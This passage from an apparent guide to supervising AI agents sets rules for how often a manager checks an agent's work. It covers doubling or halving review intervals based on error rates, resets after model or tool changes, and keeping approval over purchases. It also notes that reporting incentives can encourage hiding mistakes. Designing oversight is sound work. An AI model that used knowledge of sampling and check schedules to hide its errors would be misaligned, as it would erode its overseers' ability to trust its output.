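|---|---|
| The estimate has fallen to a quarter of the assumed rate | Double the interval |
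| The estimate has risen to four times the assumed rate | Halve the interval |
| A serious error | Halve the interval at once, and return to the starting interval if the cause is unclear |
| A new model version or a major change to its instructions | Return to the starting interval until the agent has passed a rerun of old tasks |
| A new tool | Recalculate the interval with the new damage, and check the first few uses |
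| A new kind of task | Use the starting interval for that kind of task only |

Without errors, the first two doublings come after 30 and 150 checked tasks, as in the earlier table. One minor error raises these numbers to 70 and 310. For work where an error would be very damaging, the manager can use the 95% upper limit instead of the estimate, which shortens every interval in that table by about 40%. No experiment has tested this rule, and the starting weight of ten tasks is a judgment.

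A supervisor can review work less often and still keep close control over some decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a gradual approach in which operators choose among several kinds of oversight, depending on how long a task is and how much is at stake. People can review plans, change a proposed action or redirect an agent partway through. After 150 clean forecasts, for example, the shop could check the agent's work a quarter as often but still approve every purchase order, because with a 95% upper limit of 1.9% on the error rate, about one forecast in 50 could still be bad.

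The rule can also give people a reason to hide mistakes, as ratings and bonuses can. The manager can avoid this by basing the estimate only on randomly chosen tasks. If the analyst reports a mistake in another task, the manager should help correct it and keep the interval the same, unless the mistake is serious enough to need closer checks straight away.
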